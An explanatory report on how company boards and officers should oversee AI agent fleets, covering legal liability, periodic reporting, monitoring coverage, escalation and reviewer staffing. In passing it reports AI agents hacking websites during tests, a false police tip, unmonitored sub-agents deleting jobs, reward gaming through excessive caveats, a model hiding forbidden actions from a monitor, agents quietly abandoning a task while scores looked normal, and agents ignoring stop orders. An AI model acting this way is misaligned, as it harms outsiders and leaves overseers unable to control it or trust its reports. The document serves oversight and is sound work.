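Some think agents expose boards and officers to liability. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that piecemeal oversight at the operations level isn't enough, and that directors need to look at AI risk across the whole company. Many companies would struggle to show that their directors do this, because they can't list their agents. Agents also leave far more records than staff do, so a plaintiff may be able to prove from the logs that a warning reached an officer's screen on a particular day.

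According to Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight*, claims can also arise from evidence that the monitoring itself has failed. Suppose the wholesaler's monitoring program reports two leaks every month while customers' complaints rise from five to fifty. An officer can't ignore alerts that never appear, but one who sees both figures and does nothing has arguably ignored a warning about the program.

Plaintiffs have had some recent successes. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let oversight claims proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that an $8 billion claim by Meta shareholders went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so. Shareholders have also begun to sue directors over AI, though not over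 agents. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes a derivative suit at Adobe that followed copyright claims about its AI.

The other view is that the standard hasn't changed, and the August ruling on Boeing is the best evidence for it. If 95 pages of reports about faulty aircraft parts contained no red flag, a chart of agent errors is unlikely to be one. Most agent failures, such as a false payment or a deleted test file, are also business risks. Even Matera holds that AI changes how people prove good faith, not what the law requires, and thinks the richer records could help either side.

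This second view is more convincing. Agents make it easier to prove what an officer knew, but bad faith is still hard to prove. A log that shows a prompt response is about the best defence. Debevoise likewise advises boards to assign responsibility clearly and to record at the time how they dealt with each risk. According to Ervine, such a record can also dissuade shareholders from suing.

Security chiefs worry more about being sued or prosecuted than Delaware law gives them reason to. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2026 report by the software company Splunk in which 78% of them were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. An officer who reports bad news promptly is in a very different position from the defendant in the best-known case against a security chief. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing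 a federal investigation by hiding a data breach.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Outsiders can hold the company itself liable much more easily. They usually need to show only negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not answer such a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *California § 1714.46*, 2025), and it applies to a wholesaler that uses an agent as well as to the company that built the model.

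The section doesn't make the wholesaler liable for everything its agent does. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier was partly at fault. A customer whose address the agent revealed would have to show that the wholesaler had been careless, for example by giving the agent access to every file. The company could lose that case even if none of its officers had breached the Delaware duty, since a breach of that duty requires more than carelessness.

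Foreseeability is also at issue in California's suit against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The suit is against the company, and no court has ruled on it. If the state proves its case, evidence about who knew of the weak safeguards could also help a shareholder bring an oversight claim.

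### Laws that name a person or set a deadline

Delaware's duty of oversight is vague about who must report what, and by when. Some other laws are more specific, though they cover only financial firms or the developers of the most powerful AI models.

| Law or guidance | Whom it covers | Named person, deadline or audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK senior managers regime | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A senior manager answers for each main area and must take reasonable steps |
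| Singapore's draft guidelines on AI risk (November 2025) | Financial institutions | The board and senior management oversee AI risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days to report a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours to report one |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

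The British regime is the strictest on individuals. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove bad faith. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready before a disastrous move to new computer systems in 2018. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe could be penalised on similar grounds, whereas a Delaware court would probably dismiss an oversight claim on such facts.

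Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, relies on guidelines that are not legally binding, though it can consider them when it assesses a firm. Its guidelines on individual accountability already ask firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Its draft guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents, would also ask firms to inventory their AI systems and assess how much each one matters.

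The American state laws set reporting deadlines for companies but don't single out an officer. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer needs much lower internal thresholds for alerting its officers, or a deadline could pass before anybody with authority hears of the incident.

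SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share each report at least quarterly with all officers and directors except those it accuses. Anthropic's quarterly report to its board on complaints is therefore partly a legal requirement.

The reporting deadlines have two weaknesses. First, California defines critical incidents narrowly. Its category for loss of control over a model requires death or bodily injury, so the Claude models' break-ins during testing might not have qualified. Second, the 15 days start only when the incident is discovered. Anthropic took seven months to find the January 2026 break-in, and a reporting deadline would not have made it look sooner. Delaware's duty partly fills this gap because it requires a board to make a real effort to hear about central risks before anything goes wrong.

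## What a periodic report on agents should contain

A board and its officers need a regular report to learn of agents' faults before those faults do serious harm. When the wholesaler's customer agent leaked addresses, the security chief, the general counsel and the chief risk officer each knew some of the facts, but nobody put them together. Sending all three the same page of figures would have made that easier.

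Each item in the report should help someone make a decision. The number of employees who have taken a course on AI, for instance, is easy to collect and looks good in a board paper, but officers would rarely act differently because of it.

### The common page

The table shows what such a page might contain at the wholesaler. The entries are invented, and nobody has tested the suggested intervals on agent fleets.

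| Item | Example entry | Decision it serves | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet size and changes | Five agents, up from three; nobody had approved the new ones | Approve more agents, or search for hidden ones first | Monthly |
| Agents without an owner | One; its owner left on 6 November | Appoint a successor or suspend the agent | Weekly |
| New permissions | The coding agent can now read live orders | Confirm or withdraw the permission | Monthly |
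| Exceptions granted | The invoice agent may pay one cement supplier up to $8,000 until 31 December | Renew the exception, end it or change the rule | Monthly |
| Coverage | 80% of all actions, but 35% of the coding agent's | Extend monitoring or restrict the agent | Monthly |
| Incidents and near misses | 30 confirmed incidents, about 50 estimated; 12 near misses | Repair or stop an agent | Monthly |
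| Time to detect and to stop | At worst, 19 days to detect and 40 minutes to stop | Spend on finding problems or on reacting to them | Quarterly |
| Dependence on one model or supplier | All five agents use one developer's models | Pay for a fallback or accept the risk | Quarterly |
| Overdue fixes | Two; the older is 74 days late | Provide money, or lower the agent's limits until the fix is ready | Monthly |
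| What is not known | What the agent in the accounting software does with supplier data | Find out, restrict the agent or accept the risk | Quarterly |

Items that can change quickly are reported more often. Ownership of an agent is reported more often than dependence on a supplier, because an owner can resign at any time but dependence builds up over months. Detection times are reported quarterly because one month may have too few serious incidents to compare.

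The reason for a change in fleet size matters more than the number. In the example, one new agent came with an update to the accounting software, and a search of login records found the one the sales manager had set up. If a search finds two unknown agents, there are probably others, so the officers might pay for a wider search before they approve anything new.

In a near miss, an agent does something wrong but causes no harm, and the useful question is why no harm resulted. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during a test in which it had to perform example tasks on random web pages. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the tip was marked as spam, so the police wasted no time on it. Anthropic's own controls played no part in that outcome. If an outsider's filter or luck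 prevented the harm, the company should investigate the near miss as thoroughly as an incident.

Because the wholesaler depends on one supplier, it could lose all five agents on the same day, and a fault in the model could cause the same mistake in several departments. The fallback could be a second supplier, or enough trained clerks to process invoices by hand for a week.

Report writers are most tempted to leave out the last item because it looks like an admission of failure. It is easier to write, and to act on, if each gap is listed with a remedy, its cost and any drawbacks. The wholesaler could ask the accounting supplier for activity logs, which would cost little but might take months. Or it could immediately bar its agent from supplier data, which would annoy the finance department.

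### Accuracy, completeness and timeliness

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems couldn't give managers a full picture of the risks the banks faced. In January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded with the principles known as BCBS 239. They concern bank data, but most of their requirements for reports apply equally to reports on agents.

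**Accuracy** means that the figures agree with the underlying records and that somebody has checked. The committee wants controls on risk data to be as strong as those on accounting data, and it counts an error as serious if it could change a decision. At the wholesaler, the total payments in the invoice agent's log should match the total that left the bank. If the log shows $1.9 million and the bank statement $2 million, $100,000 of payments is missing from the log.

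Accuracy also requires fixed definitions, and the committee asks banks to keep a dictionary of the terms they use. "Incident" needs an entry. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes six test runs as three incidents because four of them attacked the same company. Similarly, the wholesaler could count its leak of 400 addresses as one incident or 400. The best solution is to report both the number of faults and the number of people affected.

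**Completeness** means the report covers every risk that matters and explains what it leaves out. The committee expects senior managers and the board to understand the gaps, such as subsidiaries that aren't in the figures. A company can look for gaps in its agent data by comparing its logs with the bill from the model's developer, who charges for use whether or not the agent is in the inventory. If the developer billed for ten million requests and the logs contain eight million, the logs are missing a fifth of the activity. This comparison won't reveal agents inside purchased software, because the software's supplier pays the developer for their use.

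**Timeliness** depends on how fast a risk can change. The committee lets a report's recipients set its frequency, and expects more frequent reports in a crisis, some within the day. It also accepts approximations as long as managers know how reliable they are, so a clearly labelled estimate is better than an exact figure that arrives after the decision.

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) says some banks still find it hard to produce a complete report at short notice, and suggests practising in good times. The wholesaler's chief risk officer could ask on an ordinary day for a list of all agents that can open customer files, and time how long the list takes to produce.

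The banks' record should lower expectations for such reports. In 2022, six years after the deadline for meeting the principles, supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks and found only two fully compliant, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Average ratings for timeliness and report accuracy had fallen since 2019, though stricter inspections may explain part of the fall. The committee blames fragmented old systems, underfunded projects and inattentive boards. The ratings measure compliance, so they don't show whether better reports led to better decisions.

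A wholesaler has simpler systems than a global bank, but no supervisor requires it to do any of this. It should probably get the ten items above right before adding more.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

Suppose the wholesaler's monitoring program found 30 confirmed incidents last month, in which the customer agent promised refunds it had no authority to give, for example. The number of incidents that took place depends on two other figures. Coverage is the share of agent activity that anyone or anything checks, here 80%. The detection rate is the share of real problems within the checked activity that the checks find, here 75%. The estimate is

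30 ÷ (0.80 × 0.75) = 50.

To see why, suppose 50 incidents are spread evenly over all activity. The checked 80% contains 40 of them, and the checks find 75% of those, or 30. The other 20 go unnoticed, 10 because the checks missed them and 10 because they fell in the unchecked 20%.

An incident count on its own can therefore rise when nothing has got worse. If the wholesaler improves its coverage to 95% and its detection rate to 90%, the same 50 incidents produce a count of about 43 instead of 30. A board that sees only the count may conclude that the agents are deteriorating and blame the people who improved the monitoring. If coverage instead falls to 50% and the detection rate stays at its original level, the count drops to about 19, and the board may praise staff for an improvement that hasn't happened.

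The detection rate is harder to measure than coverage, because nobody has a list of the problems the checks missed. The usual method is to plant some. If the risk staff plant 40 false refund promises in the records and the program flags 30, the rate is 75%. With so few test cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%, so the true number of incidents, estimated at 50, could be between 44 and 63. People also tend to plant the kinds of problem they have already thought of. The program probably does worse on new kinds, in which case the true number of incidents is higher than estimated.

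An average coverage figure can hide low coverage of the agents that matter most. The August 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic lists coverage by type of traffic, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). One program checked all traffic of a certain kind from the most common agent tools, and another checked a quarter of the coding agents' most consequential actions. Coverage of miscellaneous traffic fell to 0.02%. The hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all took place in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. To show such gaps, the wholesaler's page gives the coding agent's 35% coverage beside the overall 80%.

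### A check that uses complaints

Officers can test the estimate of 50 without knowing either rate by checking how many of the incidents customers complained about the monitoring program also found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose customers complained about ten of last month's incidents, and the program had already found six of them. If those ten are typical, the program finds 60% of all incidents, so the 30 it found imply a total of 50, which matches the estimate. If it had found only three of the ten, the implied total would be 100, and the officers would know that their coverage or detection rate was wrong.

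Ten complaints are too few for a precise estimate. The method also assumes that customers and the program detect incidents independently, which is doubtful because both will tend to detect the obvious ones. The estimate will then be too low.

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) says that the company's program reads the records of internal coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. Blockchain News adds that the program covered more than 99.9% of traffic and caught every case that employees had reported on their own. The fish-counting method would therefore put the program's detection rate at 100%, but that estimate could be too high, because a problem subtle enough to escape the program would probably escape employees too.

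### The deleted computing jobs

The estimate of 50 also assumes that problems are as common in unwatched activity as in watched activity. An episode in Anthropic's August report suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong.

An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated checks didn't cover this employee's use of AI, and the company kept no log of it. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents that worked without the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. One of the sub-agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found the agents when they noticed the jobs were missing.

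Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

These agents weren't a typical sample of the company's fleet. They had a vague task, access to sensitive machines and no permission checks. The same neglect had left them both unmonitored and unrestricted. This is probably common, because people who set up an agent outside the normal process usually skip several safeguards at once. Mondaq reports that, according to Anthropic, the hacking tests also ran without the safeguards and monitoring that Anthropic's public models have.

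The checked 80% of the wholesaler's agent activity contains an estimated 40 incidents. At the same rate, the unchecked 20% would contain ten, for a total of 50. If unchecked agents go wrong three times as often, the unchecked activity contains 30 incidents and the total is 70. At ten times as often, the total is 140. One episode isn't enough to establish which multiple is right. The total could also be below 50 if the company deliberately left harmless agents unchecked so that it could watch the dangerous ones. The report should therefore explain why the activity went unchecked, because 50 is a minimum if the company hadn't noticed the gap.

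The way the episode came to light is also worrying. Owners notice when their jobs go missing, but nobody would have noticed if the sub-agent had copied confidential files instead. A company learns of problems in unwatched activity only when they cause visible disruption, so a low number of known incidents there is not reassuring.

The common page might not have prevented this. An employee whose agents nobody monitors belongs under its items on exceptions and coverage, but the page can list only exceptions that somebody remembers granting, and here nobody had looked at the old instructions. A better defence is to check periodically which agents are running on the most sensitive machines, whether or not the inventory lists them. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have blocked the sub-agents. By the end of August, it had also extended its checks to most other internal uses of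 agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### When the checks find nothing

A report may also state that reviewers read a random sample of actions and found no problems. The rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, puts the highest plausible problem rate after such a result at three divided by the sample size. If reviewers find nothing in 3,000 actions, the rate could still be about 0.1%, which would mean 2,000 problems in the two million actions a busy fleet might take in a month.

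The rule comes from a calculation about random samples. If a share *p* of all actions are problems, the chance that one random action is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random actions are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a rate implausible if it would produce a sample with no problems less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. With a true rate of 0.1%, about one in twenty samples of 3,000 actions would contain no problems.

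The true rate may of course be zero. The rule gives only the upper limit, and it holds only under some conditions.

If the reviewers catch only three in four of the problems they see, the limit rises to about 2,700 problems in the two million actions. The sample also has to be random and spread across many sessions. If the 3,000 actions come from 30 long sessions, and a session that goes wrong tends to go wrong throughout, the reviewers have in effect checked only 30 independent cases, and the limit becomes 10% of sessions. The report should therefore state how many separate sessions the sample came from.

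Sampling works well for measuring common faults, such as wrong delivery dates, but poorly for ruling out rare disasters. To show that fewer than one action in two million is a disaster, reviewers would have to check six million actions, three times what the fleet does in a month, and find no disasters. The officers therefore have to rely on limits that make a disaster impossible, or at least keep the damage tolerable.

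An automatic check that raises no alarms is even weaker evidence than a clean sample, because the check may be off. Anthropic left a bioweapon filter off for its contractors for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, the switch that turned the filter off also turned off the record of what it would have caught. A monthly report would have shown no alarms, just as it would have if all the contractors had behaved perfectly. Anthropic later had a model scan the conversations it still held, and people read 62 that it had flagged and found no worrying misuse, but nobody could have learned that from a monthly report.

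Mowshowitz notes another case, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Staff found out while investigating a model's odd behaviour.

For each important check, the report should give the last date on which it caught a planted test case. This takes little effort, and an entry such as "No alarms; caught a test case on 3 November" shows that the check was working on that date, which "no alarms" alone doesn't. The commentary on yage.ai also recommends that turning off a filter should never turn off its log.

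### Time to detect and time to stop

For each serious incident, the report should give the dates it began, was noticed and stopped. Companies tend to report only how fast they reacted. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection system to access its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been open to them for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. A report that gave only the 90-minute response time would be accurate but would lead a board to spend money on the wrong thing.

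Average detection times are misleading too, because they include only the incidents that somebody has found. An incident that goes unnoticed for a year doesn't affect the average until someone finds it, and then it makes the average much worse, so a company that starts searching its old records will look slower than one that doesn't. A report is more informative if it gives the longest detection time and lists any incident that took more than, say, a week to detect.

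The report should also state who first noticed each incident. Casar's office pointed out that one of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for about three months, and that the company's reply gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught it. The search began only after a competitor announced a similar failure. If people keep learning of incidents from customers, rivals or missing files before the monitoring detects them, the detection rate is lower than the planted tests suggest.

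Earlier reports also need correcting when incidents are discovered late. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic announced three break-ins in July 2026 and, in September, a fourth that dated from January. In October it disclosed that its models had also interfered with American government websites. A report on the first half of 2026 would have been wrong when readers received it, and would still have been wrong after the first correction.

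Insurers have the same difficulty with accidents that customers haven't reported yet. They sort claims by the date of the accident and revise the totals for past years as new claims arrive. The wholesaler could do the same and show each past month's original count next to the current one. If October's count went from 30 to 41 as evidence came in, November's 28 will probably grow too.

### What each officer needs beyond the common page

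The three officers have different needs, but they should all see the same version of the common page so that nobody can later claim to have received a different one.

| Officer | Additional information | Decision it serves | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief risk officer | Estimated total of incidents, with its range; results of planted tests; how close each agent came to its spending limit | Raise, keep or lower the limits | Monthly |
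| Chief legal officer | Complaints grouped by cause; incidents that may have to go to a regulator, with the deadline; changes in suppliers' terms | Notify, preserve evidence or renegotiate | Weekly |
| Chief information security officer | Credentials of retired agents that still work; actions that the controls blocked; checks that are off or have failed a test | Revoke access or repair a control | Weekly |

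A periodic report should group related complaints. The line "six complaints about another customer's address, all from the same agent" would have made it much harder for the general counsel to treat the wholesaler's leak as six unrelated slips.

The report should include blocked actions because they give early warning of problems. If a coding agent tried to open the payroll 40 times last week and was blocked each time, no harm has occurred, but either something in its instructions is wrong or somebody is trying to misuse it.

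The board needs less detail than the officers and more explanation. The Basel Committee expects reports to contain more interpretation as they rise through an organisation, along with recommendations and progress on measures the board has already agreed, and it expects them to look ahead. The wholesaler's directors would need only a quarterly version of the common page, with a paragraph on what has changed, what management proposes and what decision it wants from them. If management wants to raise the invoice agent's ceiling to $20,000, the paragraph should include an estimate of the losses at the new ceiling.

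### Published guidance for boards

Consultants and banks have published much advice on what boards should ask about agents, but little of it covers what a report should include.

KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), the most thorough of three recent examples, advises directors to ask whether management has a company-wide view of where AI systems operate, what each may do and who is responsible for it. It also advises them to ask whether anyone has tested the means of shutting agents down, and what would happen if the company became too reliant on a supplier. KPMG wants management to show that oversight works in practice as well as in policy. These questions match several items on the common page, but KPMG suggests no figures or intervals and says only that riskier systems need closer and more frequent attention.

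A guest article for the trade body UK Finance says a board should demand "clear reporting" on AI systems, their purpose and their risks, but doesn't explain what would make a report clear. The board should also ask the chief risk officer whether AI risks are part of the company's general risk framework, and the security chief whether there are enough safeguards against attack. The article gives its authors' views, not the trade body's.

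Citi, the American bank, focuses on the decision to put an agent into use. It recommends criteria for going ahead or stopping that include "robust risk and control metrics", but it doesn't name any of those metrics.

None of the three covers what share of agent activity is checked, or how many problems the checks miss. A board could ask every question on KPMG's list, get honest and satisfactory answers, and still mistake 30 reported incidents for the true total.

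Commercial interests may explain part of this. KPMG suggests that independent assurance may be appropriate in some cases, and its guidance ends with the contact details of partners and staff who sell assurance. The UK Finance article recommends specialised tools for monitoring AI risk and promotes a regulation tracker and a paper from Wavestone, a consultancy. Both firms gain if a board finishes reading with more questions than it can answer alone. Citi has less to sell here, though it presumably hopes that directors who read its advice will bring it their business. The questions are still a reasonable agenda for a board's first discussion of agents, but a company will have to design the report itself.

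### Measures that invite gaming

When people know that their superiors judge them by a figure, they find ways, not necessarily dishonest, to improve it without improving what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Mowshowitz warns that it works in subtle ways as well as blunt ones, because people who know what they are going to measure tend to manage it.

Nearly every item on the common page can be gamed. If the finance director's bonus depends on a low incident count, staff will record incidents as "data quality issues". A department can easily meet a target of no ownerless agents by naming one manager as the owner of all of them, and it can clear its overdue fixes by moving the deadlines. It can also raise its coverage by monitoring thousands of harmless chats about opening hours while leaving the coding agent unmonitored.

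One defence against gaming is to print each figure beside another that gets worse when somebody manipulates the first. The report should show the number of ownerless agents beside the largest number owned by any one person, and the number of overdue fixes beside the number of deadlines that moved. It should also give a separate coverage figure for the agents that could do the most damage.

Dismissed alerts need similar treatment, because the quickest way to clear a backlog is to call every alert a false alarm. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about training tasks, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing them. At the wholesaler, somebody from another department could reread 50 randomly chosen dismissed alerts each month and report how many pointed to real problems.

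Keeping incident counts out of bonuses also helps, because people then have less reason to hide incidents, even though they still want to look good. A department that reports many near misses and few losses may well be the best-run one in the company, and the board should tell it so.

Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing the work. In an experiment at Anthropic, several Claude agents searched for data that looks harmless to monitors but would teach a model bad behaviour. They shared a notebook, and a program scored their results. One agent raised a concern in its written reasoning that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new methods, kept polishing old ones and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same.

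The scores continued to look normal, according to the commentary on yage.ai. The agents had written down what they were doing in plain English, but nobody read the notebook until three days later, when somebody noticed that progress was slow. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the refusal, since an AI system perhaps ought to question the task, and thinks that Claude should be free to refuse openly. The reason for the refusal hardly matters to an officer who relies on a dashboard, because the scores did not show that the agents had refused.

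### Reports written by agents

Companies will want agents to write these reports, because collecting figures from many systems every month is tedious and agents do it quickly. An agent can also read every record where a person would read a few, and because it has no bonus at stake, it may raise points that people would rather avoid. In its review of Anthropic's August report, for example, Claude raised an objection that Mowshowitz also made, about managing what one measures.

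A model can learn to write reports that only look good. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model earned it by adding excessive caveats. An officer who likes a report because it sounds candid could likewise end up rewarding caveats rather than honesty.

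A model's written reasoning is not a reliable check on its report either. Developers try not to reward a model for what it writes while reasoning, because it may learn to write whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded reasoning in several models, including in up to 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. That model then proved better at hiding forbidden actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. The percentages are small, but Anthropic had previously believed it had fixed nearly all such errors, and then found more.

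An agent's summary can also read well but be wrong. The commentary on yage.ai warns that a model may write a polished account of a task without having done the central part of it. It recommends opening randomly chosen raw records instead of examples the model selects, and deciding before a task begins what evidence will prove it done.

This suggests that the figures in the wholesaler's report should come from ordinary database queries that a person has written and tested, so that the same records always give the same number. An agent other than the one the report covers may draft the explanations and link each statement to the records behind it. It should preferably run on a different model, since the same model might overlook the same errors. A member of the oversight staff should choose the sample, follow some of the links and sign the report.

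The signature gives little assurance if the person signing only reads the draft and finds it plausible. One way to test whether signers check the figures is to alter one occasionally before they receive the draft and see whether they correct it. The officers should know about this test in advance, and someone has to make sure the false figure never reaches the board.

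## What officers must hear at once, and how much people can review

Some faults can't wait for a periodic report. When the wholesaler's customer agent leaked 400 customers' data over ten weeks, each day of delay exposed about six more people. But officers who are alerted to everything immediately soon stop reading the alerts, and staff who check agents' work all day soon stop reading it too. A company must therefore decide which events justify interrupting an officer and how much checking its people can do.

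### Approval requests, alerts and executive escalations

An approval request comes before an action. For example, the invoice agent finds a new bank account on an invoice, stops and sends the payment to a clerk for approval. An alert comes during or after an action. If the monitoring program detects that the customer agent has opened 30 files in one conversation, the agent's owner has to find out why. An executive escalation is a request for a senior officer to make a decision that nobody more junior can make, such as switching off agents in several departments.

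| | Approval request | Alert | Executive escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | May the agent do this one thing? | What is happening, and is it harmful? | Should the company stop agents, warn outsiders or accept the risk? |
| Who answers | A clerk or another reviewer | The agent's owner or the security staff | A senior officer |
| If nobody answers | The action doesn't happen | The agent carries on | The damage may spread |

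Alerts need a timer because an unanswered one leaves a possibly faulty agent running, whereas an unanswered approval request only causes delay. If the owner hasn't opened an alert within, say, 15 minutes, it should go to the security staff on duty. If no officer answers an escalation, the duty manager should be able to stop the agents on their own authority.

### Triggers for an executive escalation

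Four kinds of event justify calling an officer at any hour. The thresholds here are suggestions for the wholesaler, and nobody has tested them.

Officers must hear at once about even a single confirmed case of harm to anybody outside the company. Outsiders can't protect themselves until somebody tells them, and some legal deadlines start when the company discovers the incident.

Loss of monitoring is easier to overlook, because a failed check raises no alarms. If an agent can make payments, delete records or send data outside the company, an officer should hear about any loss of its logs or checks that lasts more than 15 minutes.

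An officer should also hear when an agent does something that nobody approved and nobody can undo. This trigger needs a minimum size, since every email is irreversible and the customer agent sends hundreds a day. It might cover losses above $50,000 and any deletion of live records. If the coding agent empties the live database, the deletion counts as irreversible until somebody has restored the backup, because the backup may not work.

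The last trigger is the same fault appearing in many agents. Suppose a supplier updates a model overnight, and the next morning the invoice agent, the customer agent and the coding agent each ignore one of their instructions. Each agent's owner gets one minor alert and has no reason to call anybody. Somebody has to compare alerts across departments and escalate when two agents show the same fault, or when five copies of one agent show it within an hour.

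Under these rules, the three mismatched payments can wait for the monthly report, but officers must hear about the first confirmed leak of an address at once. The wholesaler could test the triggers on last quarter's incidents and count how often an officer's phone would have rung. If it would have rung 40 times, officers will learn to ignore it.

### Who may stop agents and who may restart them

Reviewers who can refuse an action but can't stop the agent have little control. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers authority to stop an agent, pause a whole process, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that haven't taken effect yet, or return the work to people. The table shows one way the wholesaler could divide this authority.

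| What to stop | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance | Any reviewer, or the monitoring program | The agent's owner |
| One agent with all its copies | The owner or the security staff on duty | The owner, with somebody from another department |
| A class of agents, such as all that can make payments | Any of the three senior officers, or the duty manager if none answers | The chief risk officer and the security chief together |
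| The whole fleet | The same people as for a class | The chief executive and the chief risk officer together, least dangerous agents first |

One person can order any of these stops, but restarting more than one instance requires two people. An unnecessary stop usually delays some invoices and annoys some customers, while a hasty restart can repeat the accident. The department that runs the agent is also under the most pressure to restart it, so it shouldn't decide alone.

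Some agents are dangerous to stop. A coding agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave both unusable. Each agent's inventory entry should therefore explain how to stop it safely and who takes over its work. A fleet-wide stop should leave any agents that monitor the others running, or the security staff will be unable to see what the fleet is doing when they need to.

A reliable stop has to cut off the agent's credentials or shut down the software it runs on, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that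 agents try to find another way after a person refuses permission.

Shutting down an agent can still leave its sub-agents running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down every agent it started, and that each agent should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal fails. Withdrawing a permission also has to interrupt work in progress, because a system that checks permissions only at the start of a job will let a long job finish.

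### How many reviewers a fleet needs

Consider a company with 500 agent instances, each taking 40 actions an hour. If people spent three minutes approving each of these 20,000 actions, the company would need 1,000 reviewers at a time, or two for every instance. So it has a program check the actions and flag 1% of them for people. The number of reviewers is then

500 × 40 × 0.01 × 3 ÷ 60 = 10.

These ten would have to work without a pause. In simulations of air traffic control and missile guidance, delays grew quickly or performance fell once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. To keep reviewers at or below 70%, the company needs 10 ÷ 0.7, or 15 people after rounding up. If the agents run day and night, keeping 15 reviewers on duty takes at least 63 employees working 40 hours a week.

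| Instances | Share flagged | Flags an hour | Reviewers without pauses | Reviewers at 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (the wholesaler) | 1% | 80 | 4 | 6 |
| 500 | 1% | 200 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 400 | 20 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 10 | 15 |

A company can double its fleet in minutes, but it can't hire and train 14 more reviewers that fast. If the original 15 keep spending three minutes on each flag, they can handle at most 300 an hour, even without pauses, so the backlog grows by at least 100 an hour. They can keep up by cutting the time to about a minute and a half per flag. Rushed reviews are harder to detect than a backlog, because the queue stays short and the monthly report still shows that people reviewed every flag.

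Flagging half as many actions also solves the staffing problem, but only if the company knows the dropped flags were harmless. The review load can rise for other reasons too. For example, staff may escalate more when their company calls its agents "employees".

Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and, when the load exceeds the cap, slowing agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. To check whether reviewers are keeping up properly, they would track how long each request waits, how long the reviewer looks at it, how often reviewers refuse requests, and how many planted errors they catch. The cap is a good rule because it makes the size of the fleet depend on the number of reviewers.

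### How many agents one person can supervise

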